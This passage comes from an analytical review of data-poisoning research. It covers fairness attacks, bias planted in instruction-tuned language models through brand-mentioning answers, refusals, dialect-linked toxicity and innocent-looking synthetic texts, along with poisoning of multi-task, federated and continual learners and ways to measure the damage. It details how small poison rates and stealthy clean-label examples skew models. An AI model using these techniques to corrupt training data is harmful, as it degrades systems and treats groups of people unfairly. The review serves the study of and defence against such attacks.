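Some attackers care less about errors than about how differently a model treats two groups. One measure of this is the statistical parity difference, the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions. If a bank's model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 15 percentage points.

Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, made such a gap the attacker's objective. Their method starts from examples with flipped labels, adjusts the inputs step by step to increase the disparity, and adds the results to the training set. They tested it on artificial datasets of 2,000 cases each and on COMPAS, a reoffending dataset covering 6,167 people in Florida. On both kinds of data, the attack made the model less fair and had a smaller effect on accuracy. A comparison attack on COMPAS, designed only to lower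 accuracy, affected fairness far less.

On the artificial data, the gap widened because the model wrongly favoured more people in the privileged group. It wrongly rejected fewer people in the disadvantaged group than before, even though the gap was wider. When the attacker had to prepare the poison on a stand-in model, results on COMPAS became erratic above about 20% poison, and accuracy sometimes fell enough to reveal the attack.

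In *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) tested two attacks on COMPAS and two other datasets, on credit and drug use, with gender as the group. In the simpler attack, they duplicated real people's records and flipped the labels on the copies, adding favourable examples for the advantaged group and unfavourable ones for the disadvantaged group. In the other, they optimised the added examples to harm both accuracy and fairness. The optimised attack widened the gaps between groups most, but the duplicates were harder to notice because they usually reduced accuracy less.

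Both attacks generally harmed fairness more than the objective from Solans and colleagues, but Mehrabi and colleagues tested that objective inside a different attack procedure rather than rerunning the original attack. They calculate the poisoning rate by dividing the number of poisoned examples by the number of clean ones, so a rate of 0.1 is about 9% of the final training set and a rate of 1 is half of it, which few outsiders could supply. Both teams present their results as graphs, which show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size. An attacker could use similar optimisation to harm one task by adding examples to another.

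### Language models that learn to lean

Biased samples can skew the answers of a model that writes free text, even though it has no fixed set of labels to get wrong. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) tested this on a set of 52,000 instructions with answers, replacing 1% to 10% of the answers with ones written by GPT-3.5 that either mentioned McDonald's or politely refused to help. This alters existing examples instead of adding new ones, but it belongs here because an answer that mentions a brand can still be good, and the bias comes from how many answers mention the same brand.

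The fine-tuned models also mentioned McDonald's when tested on a separate set of instructions written by people. One listed it first when asked for famous Swedish companies. Brand mentions became more common as the poisoning rate rose, and the largest of three OPT models (350 million to 6.7 billion parameters) was the most susceptible. Llama-2-7B was less susceptible than the older Llama-7B at rates up to 5%. An attacker could slant preference data in the same way by adding pairs in which the preferred answer mentions the brand.

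The researchers call both attacks clean-label, but the term fits the brand mentions better than the refusals. GPT-4 gave the original answers an average score of 8.07, those with the brand 7.95 and the refusals 4.36, so a check on answer quality could catch many of the refusals. The study reports that poisoning hardly changed a model's average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which went from 25.39% to 25.36%. But guessing among MMLU's four options yields 25%, so the clean model was already near chance and its score had little room to fall.

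In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) used GPT-4o to write prompts in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), each with a toxic answer that expressed one of ten stereotypes about Black people. They mixed these with either 4,000 or 15,000 examples from Dolly, a public instruction dataset, and fine-tuned four models. Detoxify, an automatic classifier, scored the toxicity of the models' answers to prompts in AAVE and to the same prompts in Standard American English. Each cell below gives the AAVE score first.

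| Poisoned examples | Rate | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Qwen 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.6 / 0.3 | 5.3 / 0.8 | 1.0 / 0.7 | 1.0 / 0.4 |
| 4 in 4,000 | 0.1% | 1.0 / 0.0 | 1.8 / 1.7 | 0.7 / 0.8 | 5.5 / 1.1 |
| 40 in 4,000 | 1% | 8.0 / 1.8 | 3.4 / 1.2 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 10.8 / 9.5 |
| 200 in 4,000 | 5% | 23.8 / 11.5 | 35.1 / 4.5 | 2.5 / 2.1 | 14.5 / 4.9 |
| 50 in 15,050 | 0.33% | 1.0 / 0.6 | 16.6 / 0.4 | 0.9 / 0.9 | 10.1 / 4.3 |
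| 100 in 15,100 | 0.66% | 4.4 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 1.2 | 12.2 / 6.3 |
| 200 in 15,200 | 1.31% | 66.1 / 7.4 | 2.4 / 1.8 | 24.1 / 1.9 | 20.0 / 0.5 |

The poisoned Llama and Mistral models gave more toxic answers to AAVE in every setting. With 200 poisoned examples, the AAVE score was above its clean value in seven of eight cases. This is reasonable evidence that a few hundred examples can make a model treat speakers of a dialect worse.

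Other claims in the study are weaker. Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible, but at a 1.31% poisoning rate the smaller Llama scored 66.1 and the larger one 2.4. In four of its six poisoned settings, the larger Llama was less toxic towards AAVE than without poison. They also say Standard English was largely unaffected, but the smaller Llama's score for it rose from 0.3 to 11.5. Each setting has a single score with no measure of variation between runs, so much of this may be noise. Qwen sometimes answered in Chinese, which lowered its scores.

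It is also unclear whether the researchers fine-tuned the models in the top row. The table lists 4,000 clean examples for them, but the text calls the clean models "pretrained". If those models weren't fine-tuned, some of the increase could come from fine-tuning itself, which can weaken a model's safety training even when the data are harmless.

Anyone reading the toxic answers in that study would have noticed them. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to pass on a bias through texts that look innocent. They weakened a model's safety training and told it to assume a stereotype, such as that men are better leaders, while it wrote stories and code. They then removed every text that a keyword filter or a second language model flagged as referring to the stereotyped group, even indirectly, and fine-tuned three ordinary models on the rest.

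The test questions did not contain enough information to answer them, so the right response was always "unknown". The bias score combines a model's preference for the stereotyped answer with its rate of wrong answers. Training on the stories raised the average score over four stereotypes by 25.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 19.5 for Mistral-7B and 16.4 for OLMo-2-7B. Training on code raised it by 15.8, 2.5 and 5.5 points, respectively.

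These are the highest values reached during training, so they overstate the attack's effect. A model that had merely become worse at recognising unanswerable questions could also score higher. The three models were trained only on the biased model's texts, so this tests whether readers can spot the skew, not whether it would survive in a mostly clean pool.

### When clean data outvote the poison

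Adding mislabelled examples has largely the same effect as flipping labels, but takes more changes because the correct examples stay in the pool. If an attacker copies random examples, reverses their labels and adds them until they make up 20% of the pool, the resulting distribution is the same as if the attacker had flipped 20% of the labels at random. Starting from 10,000 examples, the attacker needs 2,500 additions or 2,000 flips. Making "toxic" the majority label among 40 harmless comments about a neighbourhood takes 41 additions or 21 flips.

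The difference between adding and flipping is larger when the attacker wants to push a mixed group to one extreme. To cut the positive share of the 100 group reviews from 50% to 33%, the attacker can add 50 negative reviews or flip 17 positive labels. Cutting it to 10% takes 400 additions or 40 flips, because each flip removes a positive label, while additions only outnumber the positive labels. If the added labels must be correct, the attacker cannot directly teach the model that praise is negative. These numbers come from arithmetic, and none of the experiments above compared adding with flipping on the same data. An outsider who can only submit texts cannot flip existing labels.

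Clean examples also have to involve the same feature to offset the poisoned ones. The 9,900 reviews that never mention the ethnic group are no evidence against a link between the group and complaints. If the company collected another 10,000 reviews like its original ones, the overall poisoning rate would halve to 0.25%, and the 100 new mentions would lower the local rate from 33% to 20%. If the new reviews came from a source that never mentions the group, the overall rate would still halve, but the local rate would stay at 33%.

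Adding clean data can strengthen a false link. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, together with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. The network then classified 9.8% of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7 when they had the patch. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, that figure rose to 60.5%. The researchers think the network could at first link the label 7 to the shapes of the digits, and that the clean pictures ruled this out, leaving the patch as the better predictor.

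This requires a feature that the poisoned examples have and the clean ones lack. The 100 clean reviews that mention the ethnic group share the feature, so more reviews like them would weaken the link. The dialect study probably comes closer to meeting the requirement. If Dolly contains hardly any AAVE, close to 100% of the AAVE examples in the fine-tuning data were poisoned, even when the overall poisoning rate was 0.1%.

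## How corruption in one task reaches the others

A false toxicity label can damage sentiment predictions only through something the two tasks share. In most neural networks, the tasks share a set of layers whose effect is hard to write down exactly. Linear models are easier to analyse because a single table of numbers can link the tasks, and simple arithmetic shows how much corruption passes between them. Zhao, An and colleagues analysed this linear case in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Task Relationship Learning* (2018), although Rezaei and Liu wrote in 2019 that nobody had studied the security of multi-task learning.

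### A learned table of task relationships

A linear model multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. In multi-task relationship learning, each task has its own linear model, and training also estimates a covariance matrix O with one row and one column per task. A positive entry in O means that two tasks' weights tend to point the same way, a negative entry means that they point opposite ways, and a zero means that the tasks are unrelated. If W is the matrix whose columns are the tasks' weights, training minimises

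(sum of the tasks' average errors) + (l1 ÷ 2) × tr(W Wᵀ) + (l2 ÷ 2) × tr(W O⁻¹ Wᵀ)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The l1 term keeps all weights small. The l2 term makes it costly for two tasks to have very different weights if O records them as similar. O must be a valid covariance matrix with a trace of 1, because otherwise training could shrink the last term to almost nothing by making O enormous.

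The attacker's problem has two levels, since the attacker chooses the data and training then responds to it:

choose injected examples to maximise: the target tasks' error on their clean training data

given that: W and O minimise the objective above on the clean and injected examples together

To see how poison travels, hold O fixed and solve for the weights. When the models predict numbers, Zhao and colleagues show that the weights of task p are

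w_p = sum over all tasks i of F_ip × (sum over task i's examples of α × x)

F = O (l1 O + l2 I)⁻¹

Here x is an example's features, I is the identity matrix, and α is the example's coefficient, which is proportional to the error the model still makes on it. Each task's weights therefore combine examples from every task, both clean and injected. F_ip sets how much the examples of task i count towards task p.

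Suppose there are only two tasks with correlation r, so that O = ½ [[1, r], [r, 1]], and both l1 and l2 are 0.1. Then

F_12 ÷ F_11 = 2r ÷ (3 − r²)

At a correlation of r = 0.9, a poisoned example in task 1 moves task 2's weights 82% as much as it moves task 1's. This falls to 36% at r = 0.5, 7% at r = 0.1, and zero at r = 0. At r = −0.9, task 2's weights move 82% as much, but in the opposite direction. If the developer sets l2 to only 0.01, the 82% at r = 0.9 drops to 46%, but task 1's clean examples then also help task 2 less.

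These percentages assume that O and every example's pull stay constant. In practice, task 2's clean examples fit worse as its weights move, and their pulls grow and counteract the shift. So task 2 will usually move less than the formula gives, especially if it has good data of its own.

### Poisoning one task to harm another

Zhao and colleagues study direct and indirect poisoning, and add a hybrid attack that can poison both the target tasks and other tasks. Their example of an indirect attack is on a recommendation system that treats each customer as a task. The attacker can't change another customer's ratings, but can open as many fake accounts as needed and use them to rate products.

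The algorithm starts from random injected examples and repeatedly adjusts their inputs to raise the target tasks' error, retraining the models each time. The labels stay fixed, so this is a form of biased sample injection and doesn't show the effect of flipping labels. Each adjustment is proportional to F_ip, so if that entry is zero, the attacker can't improve the injected examples. The attacker also knows the whole system, as in most worst-case experiments on single tasks.

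The researchers tested the attacks on three datasets. Sarcos has seven tasks, each of which predicts the torque at one joint of a robot arm from 21 measurements. Landmine has 29 tasks, one per minefield, in which a model decides from radar features whether an object is a mine. From MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they made ten tasks of the form "is this a 3 or not?". In each test they picked about half of the tasks at random as targets. Direct attackers poisoned the target tasks, and indirect attackers poisoned the other tasks. The researchers compared both with attackers who injected random examples.

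Direct attacks did the most damage. On Sarcos, they raised the average error by about 50% when the attacker injected 30 examples for every 100 clean ones, a poisoning rate of 23%. Optimised poison was much more harmful than random poison in both direct and indirect attacks. Depending on which tasks the attacker could reach, the optimised indirect attack caused either more or less error than random examples injected directly into the targets.

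On MNIST, indirect attacks had almost no effect. Each digit task had 300 positive and 300 negative examples, enough to learn a good classifier alone, so the tasks gained little from each other and training found only weak correlations between them. This suggests that a task is most vulnerable to indirect attacks when it has little data and relies on a related task, which is also when multi-task training is most useful.

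The indirect attackers in these tests were powerful, since they poisoned up to half of all tasks at once (14 of 29 on Landmine). The learner also had no defence, although some algorithms provably tolerate a limited share of bad tasks. We therefore can't infer from these results what an attacker who controlled a single task could achieve.

Poison can also change O itself. In one hybrid attack on Sarcos, the attacker injected examples equal to 30% of the clean data into tasks 2 to 5. The learned correlation between tasks 2 and 3 went from −0.99 to 0.99, so examples that had pushed the two models apart now pushed them together. After the attack, the poisoned tasks generally had strong positive correlations with each other. A developer who measures correlations on clean data may therefore underestimate how far poison can spread between tasks. But tasks 2 and 3 were both poisoned, so this case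 doesn't show that an attacker can create a link to a task whose data they haven't poisoned.

### When each task's data stay on a separate device

In federated learning, participants such as phones, clinics or companies, called nodes, train a model together. Each node trains on its own data and shares only what it has learned. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Federated Machine Learning* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2020) adapts the two-level attack to a federated system with one linear model per node and a matrix of relationships between the nodes. The attack again optimises the inputs and keeps the labels fixed.

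They used data on endoscope images from six clinics, the movements of 30 phone users, the 29 minefields, and two symptom scores for 42 people with Parkinson's disease. Half of the nodes were targets. They injected poisoned examples into each node the attacker could reach, equal in number to 20% of the node's clean examples, so 17% of its data was poisoned. The table shows the average error over ten runs, as a percentage for the first three datasets and as a root mean squared error for the Parkinson's scores.

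| Data | No attack | Random direct | Indirect | Hybrid | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 6.9 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 16.2 | 28.6 |
| Phone movements | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 17.8 | 29.4 |
| Landmine | 5.7 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 13.6 |
| Parkinson's, total score | 6.3 | 13.7 | 7.8 | 22.0 | 44.9 |
| Parkinson's, motor score | 4.1 | 11.5 | 6.9 | 17.0 | 33.0 |

Indirect attacks did far less harm than direct ones. On Landmine, they raised error by 22% as much as a direct attack did. The figure was 9% for the motor score and between 2% and 4% on the other datasets. The endoscopy result could easily be due to chance, because the increase of 0.4 points is smaller than the standard error of either figure. Hybrid attackers poisoned the same number of nodes as direct attackers but chose them at random from the whole network, so some of the poisoned nodes were not targets. This probably explains why hybrid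 attacks did less damage than direct ones.

Sun and colleagues attribute the Landmine result to strong correlations between the poisoned minefields and the targets. That fits the formula for F, but it can't be the whole explanation. They found only weak correlations between the Parkinson's patients, yet the indirect attack raised the error on the motor score by two-thirds, compared with less than a third on Landmine. The amount of data may also matter. Each patient had between 101 and 168 examples, while the six clinics had over 3,000 images each on average. A clinic with that much data can learn a good classifier without help from the others, which is how Sun and colleagues explain the clinics' resistance to indirect attacks.

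### Shared layers in a deep network

The company's comment model has no matrix O that could represent toxicity and sentiment as unrelated. Every comment passes through the same shared layers, whether or not learning one task helps with the other.

Each task's negative gradient is the direction in which changing the shared settings would reduce that task's error fastest. Each training step adds up these negative gradients, multiplied by the task weights a, b and c. For a small step, the effect of the toxicity data on sentiment depends on how far the two tasks' gradients point the same way, which their dot product measures.

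In a simplified example, the shared layers have two adjustable settings. The sentiment data pulls them by (1, 0) and the toxicity data by (0.6, 0.8), with equal task weights. In arbitrary units, sentiment then improves by 1 from its own data and by 0.6 from the toxicity data. If an attacker flips labels so that the toxicity pull becomes (−0.6, 0.8), sentiment still improves, but only by 0.4. If the company had given toxicity twice the weight, the total would be 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and sentiment would get worse with each such step.

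Random flips do less harm, at least at first. An untrained model gives each comment a 0.5 chance of being toxic, so flipping a comment's label exactly reverses its pull. If someone flips a share e of the labels at random, the average toxicity pull shrinks to (1 − 2e) times its original size without changing direction. With 20% of labels flipped, the help that sentiment gets from toxicity drops from 0.6 to 0.36. Sentiment learns more slowly than it would with clean toxicity labels, but toxicity still helps it on average.

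Later in training, when the network starts to memorise the wrong toxicity labels, the effect on the sentiment task probably depends on the network's spare capacity. A large network may be able to memorise these labels without changing the features that the sentiment task uses, but in a small network, memorising them may displace useful features.

Flipping every label in one task can leave the other tasks unharmed. If all toxic comments are labelled harmless and all harmless ones toxic, the toxicity output part can fit the flipped labels just by reversing its sign. It then affects the shared layers exactly as it would with correct labels. The toxicity predictions would be as wrong as possible, but the sentiment predictions would be no worse than before. The flips that most harm one task therefore do not necessarily do the most harm to the others.

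Some training methods try to resolve conflicts between tasks. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *MTL-UE*, mention PCGrad, which projects gradients so that they no longer conflict, and other methods that set the task weights automatically. In the example above, removing the part of the toxicity pull that opposes sentiment would leave (0, 0.8), and sentiment would again improve by 1. But gradients alone don't show whether a conflict comes from false labels or from tasks that need different features, so a method that uses only gradients may hold back a clean task to accommodate a corrupted one.

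### Flipped labels at one of six clients

In *Attack Strategies and Robustness Certification in Decentralized FMTL Systems*, a master's thesis at the University of Zurich, Wang (2025) tested label flips in a federated system with no central server. Six clients each train a deep network, ResNet-18, and share most of its layers but keep their own output parts. Three clients work on one task and three on another. Clients with the same task average their shared layers, and a "conflict-averse" step then combines the two groups' updates.

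In one experiment, the first group classified photographs of animals and the second classified photographs of vehicles. Wang randomly flipped labels at one animal client. That client's F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most cases of a class and raises few false alarms, fell from 0.77 to 0.05. The other two animal clients' scores hardly changed (0.72 to 0.74 and 0.75 to 0.74), and the vehicle clients' scores changed by less than 0.02.

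The second experiment used photographs of faces. One group of clients predicted 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the person was smiling, and the other located the eyes, nose and mouth. Random flips at one attribute client cut its F1 from 0.59 to 0.14 but again left the other clients almost unchanged. Targeted flips, in which Wang relabelled cats as dogs at one animal client or reversed the "smiling" attribute at one face client, also left the other clients almost unchanged.

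Wang concludes that the system is robust and confines the damage to the attacked client. The measurements support the claim about confinement, but they don't show what caused it. Wang didn't test the system without the conflict-averse step, so that step may have contributed little. Averaging alone gives the poisoned client only a third of the weight within its group. Each setting was also run only once, so small changes at the other clients could be noise. One vehicle client's loss, for instance, fell by 22% when another client's labels were flipped.

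The effect also depends on whether all the labels are flipped or only some. Wang's sample code flips all of them by default. If the face experiment used that setting, each of the 40 attributes was reversed, and the client's output part could learn the reversal without disturbing the shared layers. An attacker who flipped 30% of the labels might do less damage to that client and more to the others. This is worth testing because real labelling errors rarely reverse every label.

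The poisoned client received the clean clients' shared layers in every round, but this didn't undo the damage, because its private output part still learned from false labels. In the company's model, by contrast, all toxicity labels train the same output part, so that part would learn from everyone else's correct labels as well as one dishonest worker's flipped ones.

Damage can spread between Wang's clients if the disturbance is large enough. When the attacked animal client reversed its model updates before sharing them, F1 fell by about 9% at the other two animal clients but barely changed at the vehicle clients. Doubling the update that combines the two groups lowered F1 by about a fifth or more in both groups. These attacks change the model itself and require far more access than label flipping.

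### Altered images and the tasks left alone

Yu and colleagues studied a different kind of corruption that leaves all labels correct. They add faint patterns to training images so that a network learns to recognise the patterns instead of the content, and then fails on ordinary images. The method is meant for people who want to stop others from training on their photographs, so the "attacker" is the owner of the data.

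In one experiment, they used UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labeled by age group, race and gender. They made two of the three tasks unlearnable by tying the patterns to those tasks' labels, and left the third untouched. They then trained a joint model with shared layers and a separate model for each task. The table shows the accuracy on the untouched task.

| Tasks targeted | Task left alone | Joint, clean | Joint, altered | Separate, clean | Separate, altered |
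|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and race | Gender | 92.5 | 88.5 | 91.9 | 91.0 |
| Age and gender | Race | 84.1 | 78.8 | 84.5 | 82.7 |
| Race and gender | Age | 60.3 | 52.6 | 60.5 | 57.1 |

The separate models serve as a control because they train on the same altered images but share nothing with the targeted tasks. Their small losses therefore come from the images alone. The joint model lost three to four points more in each case, which is the best estimate of the damage that passed through the shared layers. Yu and colleagues think those layers learned both the real features and the false patterns.

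On clean images, joint training barely raised the average accuracy over the three tasks, from 78.92% with separate models to 78.97% with the joint model. In the linear models, a task that gained nothing from the others was largely safe from their poisoned data, because training could learn that the tasks were unrelated. Shared layers seem to offer no such protection, since every task has to use them.

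Sharing might also protect a corrupted task, because clean labels for another task could force the shared layers to keep real features that the corrupted task can use. The same experiment offers some evidence of this. When Yu and colleagues targeted race and gender, accuracy on race fell to 16.5% in the separate model but only to 35.5% in the joint one, which was still learning age from clean labels. Accuracy on gender was also slightly higher in the joint model, at 56.8% against 53.0%. In the other two combinations, however, the targeted tasks did about equally badly in both kinds of model, with differences of less than three points, so there is too little evidence to count on this protection.

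When all tasks were corrupted, joint models usually did worse than separate ones. On CelebA, a set of face images labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, an older pattern-making method called EM cut the average accuracy of joint models from 91.1% to 75.7%, while separate models stayed at 89.9%. Yu and colleagues explain that layers shared by several tasks pick up similar false patterns more easily. One version of their own method cut accuracy to 58.7% for joint models and 76.4% for separate ones.

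Changing the task weights didn't help. With that version of the method, accuracy was between 53% and 61% under five weighting schemes, two of which adjust the gradients to balance the tasks. A bigger network didn't help much either. Accuracy was 60.1% with ResNet-50, a deeper version of ResNet-18. But every task was corrupted in both experiments, so they aren't a fair test of whether a weighting scheme can contain one bad task, and they provide little evidence about whether spare capacity would keep one task's errors from affecting the others.

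An outsider could not easily use this method against a shared pool, because it requires control of nearly all the data. Yu and colleagues also trained models to label the parts of indoor scenes. With every image altered, the models labelled 33.1% of pixels correctly, down from 75.0%. Accuracy rose to 63.5% when 20% of the images were left clean, slightly higher than when models were trained on those clean images alone.

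### Damaging a task the model has already learned

A developer may also train one model on several tasks in sequence, which researchers call continual learning. The main difficulty is that a network tends to forget old tasks as it learns new ones. Some methods, such as elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and synaptic intelligence (SI), discourage changes to settings that mattered for earlier tasks. Generative replay instead trains a second network to imitate the old examples and mixes its output with the new data.

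In *PACOL*, Liu and Ditzler (2023) tested whether poisoning the data for later tasks could make a network forget an earlier one. The networks learned five tasks in order. The attacker took examples from the first task, gave them wrong labels and added them to the training data for the fourth and fifth. This attack combines label flipping with injection, and it is indirect because the first task's training data stay clean. The table gives accuracy on the first task after training on all five, with the poisoning rate measured on the data for the later tasks.

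| Learner | Data | Clean | 1% flipped | 3% flipped | 3% altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Rotated digits | 63.2 | 60.8 | 41.1 | 58.2 |
| SI | Rotated digits | 54.5 | 44.7 | 29.5 | 49.3 |
| Replay | Rotated digits | 93.3 | 49.6 | 22.4 | 84.7 |
| Replay | Pairs of digits | 87.1 | 22.9 | 8.9 | 68.0 |
| Replay | House numbers | 71.0 | 35.5 | 20.1 | 65.0 |
| Replay | Photographs | 78.3 | 76.9 | 71.9 | 76.3 |

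With 1% flipped examples, the replay network's accuracy on the first pair of digits fell from 87.1% to 22.9%, while its accuracy on the other four pairs stayed within about four points of the clean result. But with 3% flips, accuracy also fell by ten points on the second set of rotated digits, perhaps because it contained the same digits at a different angle. On photographs, the attack had little effect at either rate.

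Such small rates can do so much damage because the original examples of the first task are gone by the time the fourth task arrives, leaving little to offset the poison. For EWC and SI, all the first-task examples in the new data have false labels, so the local poisoning rate is 100%. Replay should offer more protection, since imitations of old examples make up three-quarters of the training objective at the fourth task. Its poor results may arise because the network can tell real images from imitations, and so learns correct labels for the imitations but false ones for the real images used in the test.

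If the company trained on all three of its collections at once, thousands of correct labels would weaken the effect of the same false ones. The company would lose that advantage if it later updated the model on new data alone, as developers often do when they fine-tune a language model in stages.

The last column of the table shows a subtler attack, which gives *PACOL* its name. The attacker slightly alters inputs from the later tasks, leaving their labels correct, so that training on these inputs changes the network in nearly the same way as training on mislabelled first-task examples would. Rezaei and Liu had asked whether a few correctly labelled examples for a new task could ruin performance on old ones. For the digit pairs, a 3% share of altered examples lowered accuracy on the first pair from 87.1% to 68.0%. This is a serious drop, but flipped labels lowered accuracy far more.

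That attacker could see the network's settings, but this access did not matter much. An attacker who knew neither the settings nor the network's design, and who prepared the alterations on a stand-in trained with similar first-task data, still reduced accuracy to 65.5%.

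## How damage across several tasks is measured

The experiments on shared training measure damage by average error over the target tasks, one client's F1 score, or accuracy on the one task the attacker left alone. These measures are hard to compare, and some can look normal even when performance on one task has collapsed. Corrupting each task's data in turn and scoring every task each time gives a fuller measurement.

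### A row for each corrupted task

The company would first train its comment model on clean data and test it on comments whose labels it trusts. It would then corrupt the sentiment data, retrain the model from scratch and test all three tasks again. It would do the same with the toxicity data and the topic data. The accuracy scores in this table are invented.

| Data corrupted | Sentiment | Toxicity | Topic |
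|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 80 | 40 |
| Sentiment | 79 | 77 | 39 |
| Toxicity | 88 | 60 | 39 |
| Topic | 90 | 80 | 32 |

Cells whose row and column are for the same task show direct damage, and the other cells show indirect damage. Here corrupt toxicity data lower the sentiment task's score by two points, while corrupt topic data harm only the topic task. Tasks that learn little from each other, like the digit tasks in the MNIST experiment, would show almost no indirect damage.

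Because indirect effects are often small, each row needs several training runs with different random seeds. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between one clean run and one corrupted run has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a two-point loss could easily be due to chance. With five runs of each, the standard error of the difference drops to 0.6 points, and a two-point loss is a clear effect. Each corrupted run should also use a fresh selection of examples, or the result will describe only one set of flips. Testing three tasks at five poisoning rates with five seeds takes 75 training runs, plus five clean ones.

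More runs do not help if the test set is too small. With 1,000 topic comments and an accuracy of 40%, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the one-point loss in the table is a difference of ten comments. The uncertainty in the loss is smaller if both models get mostly the same comments right, but a difference of ten comments is still weak evidence.

### One attack, several totals

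Suppose the company has 8,000 test comments for sentiment and 1,000 each for toxicity and topic. For the attack on the toxicity data, pooling all the test comments gives

accuracy before = (8,000 × 0.90 + 1,000 × 0.80 + 1,000 × 0.40) ÷ 10,000 = 84.0%

accuracy after = (8,000 × 0.88 + 1,000 × 0.60 + 1,000 × 0.39) ÷ 10,000 = 80.3%

The pooled score falls by 3.7 points, although the toxicity score falls by 20, because toxicity makes up a tenth of the test. If the company had tested the same two models on 8,000 toxicity comments and 1,000 for each of the other tasks, the pooled score would have fallen by 16.3 points.

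*Attentive Single-Tasking of Multiple Tasks* (2019) uses a measure that gives every task equal weight. Adapted to poisoning, it is

relative drop = (clean score − corrupted score) ÷ clean score

mean relative drop = sum of the relative drops ÷ number of tasks

For metrics where lower is better, such as error, the subtraction is reversed. The three tasks lose 2.2%, 25% and 2.5%, so the mean relative drop is 9.9%. The mean would be the same if each task had lost 9.9%, which would be a very different problem for the company. The worst-task drop, the largest of the three, is 25%. It shows the toxicity failure, but it would also be 25% if all three tasks had lost a quarter of their accuracy.

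The 2019 study, which did not involve poisoning, used the mean relative drop to compare one model that performs several tasks with separate models for each. In one of its experiments, joint training on five image tasks lowered performance by 6.62% on average. The right baseline for measuring damage from an attack is therefore a joint model trained on clean data, because comparing a poisoned joint model with clean separate models would also count the loss from joint training as damage.

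Estimating the angles of surfaces accounted for more than two-fifths of that 6.62%. It was the only task scored by its error, which rose 14.4%, from 14.90 to 17.04. Scores on the other four fell by between 3% and 7%. Relative drops depend heavily on whether a study counts successes or mistakes. In the company's example, the error rates rise from 10% to 12%, from 20% to 40% and from 60% to 61%. The mean relative increase in error is 40.6% (from increases of 20%, 100% and 1.7%), while the mean relative drop in accuracy for the same models is 9.9%.

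The score expected from guessing also matters. If half of the toxicity test comments are toxic, guessing would get 50% of them right, so the model has lost 20 of the 30 points it scored above chance. A low starting score can also inflate the mean, as GPT-2's poor translations did in the study of noisy fine-tuning data. Readers need the raw scores to notice these effects.

When results are averaged across tasks, gains in one task can offset losses in another. *Learning to Multi-Task by Active Sampling* (2017) describes an extreme case in game-playing, where scores have no upper limit. A model trained on k tasks can meet its target on average by scoring k times the target on one task and zero on all the others. The paper therefore caps each task's ratio of score to target at 1, so that extra success on one task cannot make up for failure on another. It also defines versions of the measure that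 use the geometric and harmonic means, both of which fall to zero if the ratio for any task is zero.

*Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) points out that the mean relative drop does not account for how much results vary with hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. Its researchers therefore searched for good settings for every model they compared. In a poisoning experiment, settings chosen on clean data may work poorly on the corrupted data, for example by letting training run until the network has memorised the wrong labels. Part of the measured damage would then come from the settings. But a company unaware of the attack would tune its model on comments from the same corrupted pool, so a realistic test might also tune on corrupted data.

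Yu and colleagues reported their face-photograph results in nearly this form, though they corrupted at least two tasks at a time. The table shows what percentage of its clean accuracy each task lost in the joint model, and the last column gives the mean relative drop.

| Tasks corrupted | Age | Race | Gender | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and race | 79.0 | 75.6 | 4.3 | 53.0 |
| Age and gender | 82.2 | 6.2 | 52.5 | 47.0 |
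| Race and gender | 12.7 | 57.8 | 38.6 | 36.4 |
| All three | 87.9 | 80.7 | 56.7 | 75.1 |

In the first three rows, the lower an attack's mean, the more it damages the uncorrupted task. Corrupting race and gender gives the lowest mean, 36.4%, but the largest indirect loss, 12.7%. A study of how damage spreads should therefore average direct and indirect losses separately. Because each row corrupts at least two tasks, the table also can't show which of them harmed the uncorrupted one.

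### Groups and poisoning rates

Even the score for a single task is an average over different people. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 toxicity test comments mention the targeted neighbourhood, and the clean model gets 80% of those 40 and 80% of the rest right. The attacked model gets 30% of those 40 right and still 80% of the rest. The task's accuracy falls by two points, to 78%, but the group gap, which is accuracy on the other comments minus accuracy on the group's, rises from zero to 50 points.

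The gap between the two groups' scores can shrink when the model gets worse for everyone, so a study should report both scores as well as the gap. Forty comments are too few for a precise estimate, since the standard error at 80% accuracy is about six points. Detecting a small gap would require a separate, larger test set for the group.

Repeating the measurement at several poisoning rates gives a damage curve. Two attacks that do equal harm at 20% may differ greatly at 2%, which is closer to what an outsider could manage. Fendley and colleagues report that the success rate of attacks on language models commonly climbs steeply at first and then levels off. In one example they reproduce, most of the increase came between 1% and 5%, with little more up to 40%. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) reports a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and its effect,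 so the curve is straight when one axis is logarithmic. Both findings concern how often an attack succeeds, and most of the attacks use triggers, so a curve for lost accuracy may have a different shape. If a curve jumps up and down, as Llama-2's did on questions when 30% and 40% of the answers were flipped, the likely cause is too few training runs.

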